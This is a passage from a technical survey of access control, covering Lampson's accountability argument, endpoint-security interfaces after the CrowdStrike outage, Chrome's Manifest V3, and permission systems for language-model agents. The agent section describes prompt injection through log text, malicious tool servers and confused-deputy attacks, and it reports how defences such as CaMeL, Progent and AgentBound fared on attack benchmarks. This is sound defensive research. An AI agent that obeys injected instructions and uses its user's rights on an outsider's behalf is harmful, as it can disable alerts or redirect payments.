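Longer logs help with rare operations but preserve rights for work that ended long ago. A log of any length may also include actions the program should not have taken. If an intruder used the program's account to read customer records in March, a policy derived from March's log allows that access to continue. An incomplete log causes further errors.

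A more cautious method uses the log to decide what to ask the program's owner. The company should first remove rights that could disable logging or change permissions, even if the program is occasionally refused an action it needs, but an unused right to read a public price list can stay. The company can rehearse restoring a backup during the recording period so that those operations appear in the log, and it can keep emergency access for whatever the policy misses. All this takes time that the automatic method was supposed to save. The history of an agent whose task changes every hour is even less useful.

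### Lampson's argument for accountability

Butler Lampson, who described the confinement problem in 1973, came to doubt that fine-grained restriction is worth the work of maintaining it. His 2004 paper starts with the example of burglary. Most houses are easy to break into, but burglars have to weigh the possible gain against the chance and severity of punishment. A lock only has to discourage casual intruders. A bank's safe deposit box gives nearly perfect protection, but people use it for very little because it is expensive and inconvenient.

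Lampson applied the same reasoning to computers, where he expected setup to cause most of the trouble. Programmers write the code once, but every organisation has to configure its own users, groups and access lists, usually with less skilled staff and poor documentation. He concluded that we should expect the setup to be wrong. Each option added for a plausible special case makes an error more likely. He wanted ordinary users to choose among at most three levels of access: themselves, their group or company, and the world. He considered detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing the attackers more important than prevention.

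Lampson (2009) argued in *Usable Security* that the burden of security is mostly the time users spend on passwords, warnings and workarounds, which organisations seldom measure. Strict rules tend to stop work, so people relax them too far, and nobody complains until the next crisis. Users also learn to "say OK to any question about security".

Lampson's alternative was to deal only with parties who can be held to account. An organisation can then accept very permissive access, because it can respond to misbehaviour afterwards. The response can be milder than prison, such as dismissal or exclusion from a community. Often it is enough to undo the action, which Lampson called the financial system's main tool for security.

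This is a strong argument against a large part of what security departments do. The table of 11 rights for the coding agent is easy to maintain, but a company with thousands of programs has millions of possible entries, and nobody can justify each one every month. The calculation above also supports him, because even an honest attempt to match permissions to need will block some necessary work.

Lampson still wanted detailed restrictions, but he wanted software to generate them from simple rules. For dealing with strangers on the internet, where accountability fails, he suggested two separate machines, a "green" one for important data and a "red" one that the owner can wipe at any time. This would replace many weak boundaries with a single strong one, though he admitted that nobody knew how to let users move information between the machines without losing too much security.

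### Where accountability is enough

Accountability works best when the harm can be undone and the person responsible has something to lose. An engineer who deletes the wrong file while using emergency access can restore it from a backup, and will have to explain the deletion the next morning. Requiring two managers to approve each command would slow every repair to prevent a few recoverable mistakes.

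The argument is much weaker when damage cannot be reversed. Nobody can undo an explosion, and Lampson himself noted that recovery does not help with secrets. The best justification for the separate safety controller is that it is meant to prevent irreversible events.

Deterrence also has limits. Lampson wrote in 2004 that mistakes matter more in national security because no police or courts can punish the attackers. Triton is such a case. The US government had publicly blamed the Russian institute, and in March 2022 it unsealed charges against one of the institute's employees, but on the same day the FBI warned that the group was still targeting energy companies. Deterrence does not act directly on a program, which has no salary or liberty to lose. A company can hold the people who deployed the program responsible, but that affects the program only through what those people do.

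Accountability also depends on the log, which is why Lampson called auditing "crucial". Suppose an employee could steal $10,000, would lose $200,000 if caught, and has a 10% chance of being caught. The expected penalty is $20,000, more than the theft would gain. If write access to the log lets the employee reduce that chance to 1%, the expected penalty falls to $2,000 and the theft becomes profitable, even though the punishment is unchanged.

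Undoing an action likewise requires backups that the person or program responsible for it cannot delete. A company that follows Lampson's advice can grant most permissions generously, as long as it strictly limits write access to the log archive, the backups and the rules that keep both running.

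## Monitoring access for extensions and security software, 2018 to 2026

Most companies buy their monitoring software, such as antivirus programs, which record what happens on each computer and block what looks malicious. A typical security product of the 2010s had more access than the monitor in the coding agent's table, which held two of eight rights. It ran partly inside the operating system's kernel, where a program can read or change almost anything on the machine.

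From 2018 on, Apple, Microsoft and Google each designed a narrower interface for outside developers whose programs watch other software. Google's was for browser extensions, small programs that add functions such as ad blocking to Chrome.

| Platform | What outside code could do before | What the new interface offers | The old route in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's macOS | Run inside the kernel with full access to its memory | Receive listed events, and allow or refuse some operations | Open only if the owner lowers a security setting, on recent Macs |
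| Microsoft's Windows | Run inside the kernel with full access to its memory | Receive listed events, and block some operations | Open |
| Google's Chrome | Inspect each web request and decide what to do with it | Give the browser a list of rules to apply | Closed, except for extensions that an organisation installs on its own machines |

### Apple's list of events

Before 2019, a security product for the Mac usually included a kernel extension, third-party code that macOS loads into its kernel. Wardle (2019), in *Apple’s new Endpoint Security Framework*, explains that many such products watch for programs starting or stopping and for files being created, opened or deleted, and collect details such as a program's location and code signature. This may be enough to catch a document that installs malware when a user opens it. Such monitoring requires a lot of information, but it doesn't require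 the power to change the kernel's memory, which kernel extensions also had.

Apple's Endpoint Security framework, introduced with macOS Catalina in 2019, supplies this information to programs outside the kernel. Apple engineer Daniel Roethlisberger told developers in 2022 that it replaced an audit trail and two older kernel interfaces, one of which Apple had never supported. Developers therefore no longer needed kernel extensions for this work and could package a security product as a system extension instead. A system extension runs as a separate process, so a memory error normally crashes only that process.

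A product that uses the framework registers as a client and subscribes to types of event from a list that Apple maintains. Some events are notifications, which report an operation without giving the client any say in it. Others are authorisation events, which let the client block the operation. Elastic's *macOS Windows what kernels tell you about security events part 2* gives examples of the second type, including running a program and opening or renaming a file. When a user starts a downloaded program, an authorisation event works as follows:

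1. The kernel pauses the launch and sends the client a message that identifies the program.
2. The client compares the program with its own detection rules and replies "allow" or "deny".
3. The kernel continues the launch or refuses it.

Each of these messages has a deadline, and macOS shuts down a client that misses it. This keeps a stuck monitor from freezing the computer for long, but the computer runs without that monitor until the monitor restarts. To save time, a client can also let macOS store an answer and reuse it, a practice that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted.

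### Who may become a client

A program that can see every file being opened and block any program from launching would be very useful to a spy or saboteur. Apple therefore requires an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to the developer and that the program carries in its code signature. The program must also run as root, and the Mac's owner must approve its access.

Huntress' *Endpoint Security in a macOS World* explains that the code signature contains a ten-character identifier that ties the software to its developer. Huntress concedes that some people use valid identifiers for malicious software. But Apple can withdraw the identifier from a developer who misuses it, which allows the kind of accountability that Lampson wanted.

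Outside developers gave up more in this change than Apple did. A vendor that once needed only a signing certificate for kernel code now depends on Apple to grant the entitlement, choose which events are available and decide what information each message contains.

### A faulty rule file in the Windows kernel

Microsoft let security products run in the kernel until one of them caused a worldwide outage. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent new detection rules to Falcon, its security product for Windows. One rule referred to a twenty-first input value, but the software supplied only twenty. Falcon's kernel driver tried to read the missing value from memory past the end of the list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

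The driver loaded early in start-up, so many computers crashed every time they restarted, before they could download the corrected file. Technicians had to repair a large number of them by hand.

Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos*. The damage was disproportionately large because many companies that provide critical services used CrowdStrike.

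The monitor crashed the computers it was supposed to protect, with no attacker involved, because it had kernel rights while doing a job that did not need them. Like OpenSSH's packet-reading code, the code that interprets detection rules could run without those rights, with only a small driver left in the kernel to collect events.

A staged release would also have helped. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires security vendors in the company's programme to release updates in stages, monitor the results and test their incident response.

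Staged release takes less work than redesigning a product and works for kernel drivers too. But it catches only faults that appear quickly, and it delays protection. If an attack is already spreading, a vendor that holds back a detection rule for a day leaves most of its customers exposed that day.

### Microsoft's new platform

The Windows Endpoint Security Platform follows roughly the same plan as Apple's framework. Microsoft promised selected vendors a private preview for July 2025 and announced general availability on 17 November 2026. In the first version, according to ilsoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*, Microsoft's code stays in the kernel and reports events to the security product, which runs outside it. The product applies its detection rules and, for supported operations, can have Windows block the activity.

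The first version covers activity involving files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager (which controls programs' access to files, processes and other resources). If a security product or one of its rules causes problems during start-up, Windows has a way to recover.

A security product outside the kernel can still hang, slow the computer down or apply a wrong rule. One that mistakenly blocks a hospital's patient-record program would stop the hospital's work without crashing Windows. The new design makes the computer easier to recover but does not prevent errors in detection rules.

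Vendors planned to support the platform on these dates:

| Planned date | Products |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2026 | Bitdefender Antivirus Free, Sophos Endpoint |
| February 2027 | ESET Endpoint Protection |
| First quarter of 2027 | CrowdStrike Falcon, Microsoft Defender (as a preview) |
| First half of 2027 | SentinelOne Singularity, Trellix EDRF, TrendAI Vision One |

WithSecure, which SecurityWeek named in 2025 among the vendors working with Microsoft, is not on this timetable.

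### Why vendors want to keep their drivers

*Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the eight vendors will rely far less on kernel drivers but will move only partially to the new platform. CrowdStrike presents the platform as an addition to Falcon's existing kernel protections. Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers, and ESET argued in September 2024 that security products should keep the option of using them.

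One reason is that the first version of the new platform can replace at most two of Sophos' five Windows drivers, which the company lists in *Endpoint security ecosystem*. Two of the drivers intercept file and process activity, which the platform covers. Two others intercept network activity, which is not among the four kinds covered by the first version. The fifth starts early to check for malware. Vendors needed such a driver to register a product with Windows as an antivirus program and switch off Microsoft's own.

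Vendors also worry about speed. A driver can make a decision inside the kernel, whereas an outside process has to receive a message and send a reply. If this exchange adds 50 microseconds, a software build that opens 200,000 files one after another would take ten seconds longer. Microsoft can reduce the delay by letting products filter out events they do not need, but a product that checks every file will still cause it.

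The third concern is tampering. Malware that gains administrator rights often tries to stop the security product, and an ordinary process is easier to stop than a driver. Windows can run security software as a protected process, which other programs normally cannot stop or alter, even with administrator rights. The product then depends on Microsoft's protection, although a driver also depends on the kernel.

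These are good reasons to move gradually, but the slow pace limits what the programme can have achieved by late 2026. A computer that runs the new version of a product alongside its old driver can still crash because of the driver. As with the narrower Linux flags for tracing, the benefit comes only when somebody removes the broader right.

### From inspecting requests to declaring rules

A browser sends a separate request for each item on a web page, and the text, pictures and advertisements may come from different servers. Under Chrome's older extension system, Manifest V2, Chrome could hold each request while an extension's code examined the address and other details. The code could then allow, cancel or redirect the request, so an ad blocker could use any logic its programmer could write to decide what to block.

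A Chrome extension could see nearly every address the user visited. Google argued that this access exposed users to dishonest extensions, and that pages loaded more slowly because Chrome had to wait for the extension's code. Developers of ad blockers replied that their code usually took less than a millisecond per request and that pages load faster without advertisements.

Google made its replacement, Manifest V3, public in late 2018. An extension now gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them without running the extension's code. Each rule has a condition, such as a script coming from a certain advertising server, and an action, such as blocking it. An ad blocker can work this way without learning which pages the user visits.

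However, under Manifest V3, an extension with the user's permission can still observe requests, although it can no longer hold them while it checks them. In terms of the coding agent's table, Google removed most of the write access and left the read access. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that a malicious extension could therefore keep collecting browsing data. The change mainly improves privacy for users whose extensions do not need permission to observe requests.

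The loss is clearest for an extension that learns which servers to block as the user browses. Suppose it blocks any server it has seen tracking the user on three different sites. Under Manifest V2, it could cancel the request to that server from the third site. Under Manifest V3, it can observe that request and add a rule for the server, but the rule blocks only later requests.

### How many rules an extension may have

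Google first proposed a limit of 30,000 rules per extension. Developers of ad blockers protested that EasyList, a widely used public list of advertising addresses, was longer than that on its own. Google later raised the limits and divided them by type. Chrome's developer documentation gives the main ones:

| Type of rule | Limit |
|---|---|
| Static rules, which come with the extension | 30,000 guaranteed, plus a share of a pool of 300,000 |
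| Dynamic rules, which the extension can add while in use | 30,000, of which at most 5,000 may do riskier things such as redirecting a request |
| Session rules, which disappear when the browser closes | 5,000 |
| Static rules that use regular expressions, a flexible notation for text patterns | 1,000 |

All of a user's extensions share the pool, so one can take space that another needs. Suppose an ad blocker has 100,000 static rules and needs space for 70,000 of them in the pool, but other extensions hold 250,000, leaving only 50,000. Chrome then can't load all of the blocker's lists, though the same blocker would work fully on a computer with fewer extensions.

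The limits are less severe than they look because one rule can list thousands of servers, which lets a developer combine many simple entries from a public list. This does not help with entries that need special logic, and somebody has to write and maintain the software that converts the lists.

Dynamic rules matter most when advertisers change tactics, because an extension can download new ones as data and apply them immediately. A new static rule normally reaches users in a new version of the extension, which goes through Google's store.

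### Ad blockers before and after

*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) tested whether the change made ad blockers less effective. It compared the old and new versions of four products, Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock, on 114 websites, for a total of 912 observations. It found no significant difference between any product's old and new versions in the number of advertisements blocked.

The new version of Stands blocked more trackers, which follow users from site to site, than the old one did. It blocked an average of about 26.1 per site, up from 20.0.

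The study is good evidence against the prediction that Manifest V3 would ruin ad blocking, at least for popular products on ordinary sites. It compared finished products, so it does not show that the two interfaces are equally powerful. The developers may have improved their lists while they rewrote their software, and better lists could hide a loss caused by the new interface. The result for Stands is hard to explain otherwise, since nothing in the new interface should help a blocker find more trackers.

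The statistical test may also have missed small losses because it treated the two versions of a product as if they had visited unrelated sets of sites. Some sites have far more advertisements than others, and this variation can hide a modest difference between versions. Comparing the versions site by site would have removed most of this variation.

A count of blocked items on one occasion also cannot measure how quickly a blocker adapts when a site changes its methods, or how well an extension with unusual logic keeps working. Developers were more worried about these problems. The study suggests that most users lost little. The burden probably fell mainly on developers who had to rebuild their products and on people who relied on unusual features.

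### Events that the designers left out

Ad blocking was an easy test for a fixed interface because Google knew what ad blockers did and could design rules for it. Security products have to detect attacks that nobody has seen yet. A vendor with a kernel driver can write and release its own code to watch for a new technique, but a vendor limited to a fixed list of events has to wait for a new event to be added if the technique produces none of those listed. Windows minifilters are an example of the flexibility that drivers offer. Elastic points out that developers can use these general-purpose drivers for many purposes besides reporting file events.

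Platform owners reply that they can extend the list. Phorion's *Reverse Engineering macOS 26.4's Undocumented Socket Bind Events* confirms that each macOS release adds new events, but the seven added in macOS 26.4 were the first to come without documentation. Apple labelled them only "reserved", numbered 0 to 6.

Researchers worked out what four of them do by subscribing to them and examining the raw data. Wardle identified two that concern network connections, one a notification and the other an authorisation event. Phorion analysed two that concern socket binding, in which a program claims a network address on the computer, often to accept connections. These four events would help a security product notice a program that opens an unexpected connection, but relying on them is risky because Apple has made no promise about how they work and could change them in the next release.

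Customers get even documented events only after they update their operating systems, while a vendor can update its own driver on old systems too. Developers of agent runtimes that accept outside plug-ins face a similar choice between offering a short list of events and allowing broad access.

For most vendors, a fixed list of events is still a reasonable substitute for kernel access. Much of what their products monitor is files, processes and network connections, and third-party code in the kernel puts every customer at risk whether or not it catches an unusual attack. A sensible compromise would be to let vendors keep kernel access for the few functions the interface lacks, review that code more strictly, and withdraw the access as the interface adds those functions. Microsoft's programme could develop this way, but only if the company adds the missing events.

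### Platform owners as competitors

Microsoft sells its own security products, and Google earns most of its money from advertising, which many extensions block. Each therefore has a commercial interest in what outsiders can do on its platform. A platform owner could keep useful information for its own product, delay an event that a rival needs, or slow the rival's software.

CrowdStrike's executives have long criticised Microsoft's security products, according to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows*, and ilsoftware.it warns that vendors may lose some independence when detection depends on a central part of Windows. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, Microsoft answers that it consulted dozens of vendors and that the process must be "equal and transparent" for them to take part.

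Microsoft is also legally constrained by a 2009 promise to the European Commission to give rival security products access to the same Windows interfaces as its own. After the CrowdStrike outage, the company cited this promise as a reason it could not close the kernel as Apple had. But the promise concerns equal access, which Microsoft could also provide by moving its own product out of the kernel. Defender is scheduled to adopt the new platform in early 2027, as a preview. If Defender keeps a kernel driver that does things the platform cannot, rivals will have a strong argument for keeping theirs.

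Apple's case is harder to judge from outside. The technical analysis *Endpoint Security* found that the framework checks for private entitlements as well as the one available to outside developers, and that Apple's background process for the framework holds one of the private ones. This may be fair, since the software that runs an interface may need rights that the programs that use it don't. A rival would have a stronger complaint if Apple's malware protection received useful events that no outside developer could get.

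*Privacy vs. Profit* weakens the simplest accusation against Google, that Manifest V3 protects its advertising income by making ad blockers fail. Google still sets the limits and can change them, so the result could differ for a later version of Chrome. Mozilla supports declared rules in Firefox but has also kept the older interface that lets extensions hold and inspect requests. Firefox users therefore keep the more powerful ad blockers but are more exposed to dishonest extensions.

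Chrome users who dislike Google's limits can also switch to Firefox in a few minutes, but a hospital cannot replace Windows on thousands of computers just because its security vendor can't get data on one event.

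## Permissions for language-model agents, 2023 to 2026

A platform owner can list in advance the events an antivirus program needs, because the program does much the same job every day, but a language-model agent gets a new job with every request. Suppose a company's payment service starts failing at 14:00, and an engineer asks an agent to find out why. The agent needs to read that service's logs from 14:00 to 15:00. It doesn't need to change any logs or the alert rules, which determine when the monitoring system warns an engineer. The ideal permission therefore covers one service, one hour and one operation, but agents usually had far broader permissions.

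### Why agents ran with their users' rights

Much of the excess permission came from the way agents connect to tools. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which standardised these connections. A tool server is a program that offers an agent operations such as reading a file or searching the web. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) explains that many tool servers run as child processes of the agent and inherit its operating-system rights, which normally come from the user. MCP defines the messages and leaves permissions to whoever builds the application.

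Online services had a similar problem. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that should add one event to a calendar. The user has to give it access to the whole calendar interface, so it can also read and change every other event. Similarly, a credential that lets an agent query a monitoring service may also let it edit the alert rules.

Careless design only partly explains why agents are given broad rights. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows what it does and can choose its permissions from a list, and a reviewer can examine the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has only requests in ordinary language, and in effect writes a new program for each. Nobody knows which logs it will need until, for example, an engineer asks about the payment service. Broad rights are the easiest way to make sure that any request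 will work.

### The agent as a confused deputy

Broad rights matter more because the agent may follow instructions that don't come from the engineer. A service's log contains text from outside the company, such as a name that a customer typed into a form. If that text includes an instruction to disable an alert and the agent follows it, the agent becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it uses the engineer's rights on behalf of an outsider who has none.

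*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a way around authorisation as well as a weakness of models. An engineer makes a request, the model chooses the action, the runtime holds the credential and the monitoring service receives the call. The credential is valid even if text in a log led the model to choose that action, and the service cannot detect this. Surapani and colleagues propose basing each authorisation decision on two records, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of text came from. The log server appears in both because the agent is authorised to read it and its contents are untrusted.

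Capabilities solved Hardy's problem because the compiler's code kept its own statistics separate from the user's output file. A language model has no such separation, because it receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and chooses its next action based on all of it. A designer can keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions, or accept that somebody may mislead the model and limit what it can do.

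### Separate models for trusted and untrusted text

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model sees the engineer's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them under placeholder names.

For the payment failure, the privileged model requests the hour of logs. The controller fetches them, stores them as LOG1 and notifies the privileged model only that LOG1 exists. The privileged model then requests a summary of LOG1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller shows it to the engineer. An instruction hidden in the log can distort the summary, but it cannot trigger a tool call, because the quarantined model has no tools.

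Keeping log text away from the privileged model works well when the steps are the same every time, but a diagnosis usually depends on what the agent finds. If a log line shows that the database refused connections, the next step is to look at the database, but the privileged model is not allowed to read that line. A developer could let the quarantined model read the log and choose a cause from a short list, such as "database", "network" or "memory". A hostile log line could then influence the choice, but only among the listed options. This approach also requires the list to contain the real cause.

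### CaMeL and the fixed program

CaMeL, a design from 2025, develops this idea by fixing the steps in advance. As Christodorescu and colleagues describe it, the agent first writes a program to complete the task, and ordinary software can analyse that program before running it. For the payment failure, the program might fetch the logs from 14:00 to 15:00, extract the error messages, count each type and show the counts to the engineer. A hostile log line can change the counts but cannot add a step that edits an alert rule, because the program was complete before anything read the log.

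A fixed program can still handle harmful values. Suppose it emails its results to the engineer on duty, whose address it looks up in a shared file. Anyone who can edit that file can redirect the email without changing any of the program's steps. CaMeL therefore tracks where each value came from, so that a policy can block the program from sending company data to an address from an untrusted source. The agent's developers write the policy, and the software that runs the program enforces it. The model writes only the program.

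Shi, He and colleagues (2025) object in *Progent* that CaMeL requires changes to an agent's internal design and makes the agent less useful. CaMeL competes with their own system, but the loss of usefulness is easy to see in the example, because a program written before anyone has read the log cannot account for every cause the log might reveal.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL also needs tools with clear meanings, such as "read this service's logs". "Click at this point on the screen" is unsuitable because the effect of the click depends on what the screen shows. They describe ceLLMate, a system for agents that use a browser, which checks the browser's web requests instead because those requests show what a click would do.

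### Progent's rules on tool calls

Progent lets the model read untrusted text and change its plan, but checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions. For the payment failure, one rule would allow the log-reading tool when the service is "payments", the start time is 14:00 or later and the end time is 15:00 or earlier. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When Progent blocks a call, it sends the agent an error message with the reason, which distinguishes a blocked call from a broken tool.

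Writing these rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes them. It writes the first policy from the engineer's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside text. After each tool call, the model decides without seeing the result whether the policy might need to change. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

In March 2026, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* criticised Progent because both steps of a rule update depended on a language model, which hostile text, such as a log line, might mislead into relaxing the rules. In the May 2026 version of Progent, ordinary software compares the old and new policies before a change takes effect.

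A policy change is a narrowing if the old policy already allowed every tool call that the new one allows, and an expansion otherwise. Arguments such as times and file names can take too many values for a program to test every possible call, so Progent translates both policies into logical formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of conditions. The solver searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If there is none, the change takes effect automatically.

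| Proposed change to the policy | A call that only the new policy allows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read only error messages from the hour | None | Takes effect |
| Read from 13:30 instead of 14:00 | Reading the entry from 13:45 | Needs approval |
| Read the database's logs instead of the payment service's | Reading any database entry | Needs approval |
| Edit one alert rule | Editing that rule | Needs approval |

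The agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals. An organisation can also set permanent rules that no policy for a single task can override. A permanent rule against editing logs or alert rules would suit the diagnosing agent, because nobody could approve such a change by mistake.

### What Progent's tests measured

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that hide hostile instructions in the data agents read. AgentDojo covers banking, Slack messages, travel and office work, and ASB covers ten other scenarios. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.

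| Benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success without a defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, with a slight loss for some models. Shi and colleagues give no figure for the added delay. It is probably noticeable, because every tool call requires at least one more call to a language model to decide whether the policy should change.

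These results are better evidence for the model's ability to write policies than for the solver. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, so the solver's findings didn't block any of them. With updates switched off, the first policy reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, so most of the protection came from rules the model wrote before it read anything untrusted.

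The results also provide little evidence about limiting an agent to one hour of logs. In the AgentDojo tests, permanent rules let agents freely use common read-only tools that were not sensitive. The tests mainly show that Progent can stop an agent from taking harmful actions after reading hostile text.

Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent is not designed to stop attacks that stay within the agent's permissions. A false log entry that blames the wrong service would be a similar attack on the diagnosing agent. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Hand-written rules reduced attack success on ASB to zero, because a person had specified which tools to trust.

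### AgentBound's manifests for tool servers

Progent limits what the agent can ask a tool server to do, but not what the server does afterwards. AgentBound restricts the server, because a faulty or malicious log server could read other files or contact other machines regardless of what the agent asked for.

Each server comes with a manifest, a file in which its developer lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or contacting the network. The possible entries are based on Android's permissions. When the server starts, the user specifies details such as which folder it may read. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that includes only what the manifest and the user both permit.

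If the payment logs are files, the log server's manifest needs one entry, for reading files. The engineer chooses the payment service's log folder and the container makes it read-only, so the server cannot change the logs. The server also has no network access, so it cannot reach the alert rules. But AgentBound cannot limit the server to one hour of logs unless each hour's entries are in a separate file. If the logs are on an online monitoring service, the container can restrict the server to that service's address, but it cannot distinguish a request to read logs from a request to edit an alert rule.

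Thousands of existing servers have no manifest, so Bühler and colleagues had language models read the code of 296 popular servers and draft a manifest for each. Of these servers, 83.1% needed to contact the network, 74.1% needed to read files and 49.3% needed to write them. In addition, 79.6% read environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords or access keys.

The drafts seem good enough for a developer to correct, although the evidence from developers is limited. Bühler and colleagues sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers. Seventeen accepted the draft, four rejected it, four were still discussing it and 71 did not reply. The reported accuracy of 80.9% is therefore based on 21 answers. A comparison with hand-written manifests for 48 servers is more convincing, as the drafts matched on 787 of 816 entries. In 23 of the 29 mismatches, the draft omitted access that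 the human had included. Such errors are fairly safe, since they break part of the server instead of giving it too much access.

To test enforcement, Bühler and colleagues ran 14 malicious servers from two public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks from eight servers and failed to stop those from five. The result for the last server depended on which of its attacks was used. The attacks that succeeded either targeted the language model or stayed within the access the manifest allowed. One redirected a payment without contacting any forbidden address.

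The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to server startup. After that, each operation took 0.6 milliseconds longer on a Mac and 0.29 longer on a Linux machine. This is trivial compared with the time a language model takes to reply. The tests did not measure how many ordinary tasks an agent fails when its servers run under manifests.

### Permissions for a single task

AC4A attaches permissions to data instead of tools. Each permission combines an action with a place in a hierarchy that the application defines. A calendar might divide its events by year, month and day, and a log service might divide its entries by service, date and hour. An engineer could then let an agent read the payment service's log entries for hour 14 of a given day.

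When the agent makes a call, the application reports which permissions the call requires. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, a request for entries from 14:30 to 15:30 requires hours 14 and 15. If the user has granted only hour 14, hour 15 remains, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the engineer what is missing.

This precision depends on the application's developers. If they report that a call reads only January's events when it also reads half of February's, AC4A enforces the wrong limit and cannot detect the error. Permitted data can also reveal something about forbidden data. Sharma and Grossman give the example of a calendar entry marked "weekly", which reveals next week's event to an agent allowed to see only this week. Similarly, a log entry from 14:05 can quote an error from 13:50.

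For agents that use web pages, AC4A hides the protected parts of a page before the agent sees it. Anything the settings do not mention stays visible, because most of a page is harmless headings and menus. This saves much work but reverses Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, so a redesigned page could expose data until someone updates the settings. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with case studies, a game of noughts and crosses and a flight booking. These show how the checks work but do not measure how often attacks succeed.

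AgenTRIM restricts which tools an agent can see at each step of a task, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). The diagnosing agent might see the log-reading tool while it gathers evidence, but never the tool for editing alert rules. However, hiding whole tools gives only coarse control. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a simpler filter that chose whole tools once, at the start of a task. With the filter, agents completed fewer legitimate tasks and more attacks succeeded, because it could not allow a tool for one purpose and refuse it for another. Choosing again at each step should help, but an agent whose log-reading tool can access any hour can still read too much.

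PAuth, described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), concerns the credentials that agents present to online services. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a user authorise one program to act for them at another service. The authorisation typically covers a kind of operation, such as reading logs, regardless of the task. PAuth instead authorises the task the user described, without assuming that the agent is trustworthy. Ordinary language often leaves out details that a precise authorisation needs. For example, "Find out why payments are failing" does not specify a time period. *Beyond OAuth* argues that this does not make precise authorisation impossible, but a person or a system still has to supply the missing details.

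*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) avoids vague requests by having researchers list the permitted actions and resources for each task. The language model cannot add to the list, and the service checks every request before acting. One version ties the agent's token to a private key, so a thief cannot use the token without the key. This version passed all eight planned checks, including those for stolen tokens and actions beyond the task, which is evidence that a service can enforce precise permissions once it has them.

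The designs differ in how closely they can match the engineer's ideal permission:

| Design | Where the check happens | Who writes the policy | Can it enforce the one-hour limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | The controller between the models | The developer | Only if the developer builds the limit into the log tool |
| CaMeL | The software that runs the program | The developer | Yes, because the program can fix the hour before anything reads the log |
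| Progent | Between the agent and its tools | A language model, within the organisation's permanent rules | Yes, if the log tool takes start and end times |
| AgentBound | The container around the tool server | The server's developer and the user | Only if each hour has its own file |
| AC4A | Between the agent and the application | The user, in terms that the application defines | Yes, if the application divides its logs by hour |
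| Tokens for a single task | The online service | A person who reviews the task | Yes, if the service treats an hour of logs as a separate resource |

### Approval prompts and fatigue

When a policy turns out to be too narrow, someone has to decide whether to widen it. Asking the engineer to approve every tool call can be less safe than it seems, because people who see many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue, and it is an example of Lampson's complaint that users learn to agree to any security question.

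Suppose an engineer gives agents 20 tasks a day and each task needs 15 tool calls. At ten seconds per call, approving every call would take 50 minutes a day. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates were expansions that needed approval. At that rate, even if every call led to an update, the engineer would see 18 requests a day and spend three minutes on them. The rate could be much higher during a diagnosis, when each discovery may point to another service.

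Fewer requests help only if the engineer reads them. Shi and colleagues also had a person review the first policy and every expansion, which reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero. But they assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and always rejected suspicious recipients and unlimited access to sensitive tools. With a careless user who approved everything, the attack success rate was 1.0%. The rate for an engineer who is sometimes tired would presumably fall between the two.

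Fatigue raised the attack success rate by at most about one percentage point in this test, because the language model had already written fairly strict policies. Attacks aimed directly at the update process raised the rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. Fatigue would raise it much more in a system whose only protection is the prompt.

AC4A lets the user decide how an agent responds to a refusal. The agent can ask for the permission, look for another way to do the task, or propose a permission for the user to confirm. In a fourth mode, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, a language model grants whatever the agent needs. They say this mode provides no security beyond a record of what it granted, and recommend it only for experiments or where auditing is enough.

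### What a sandbox changes

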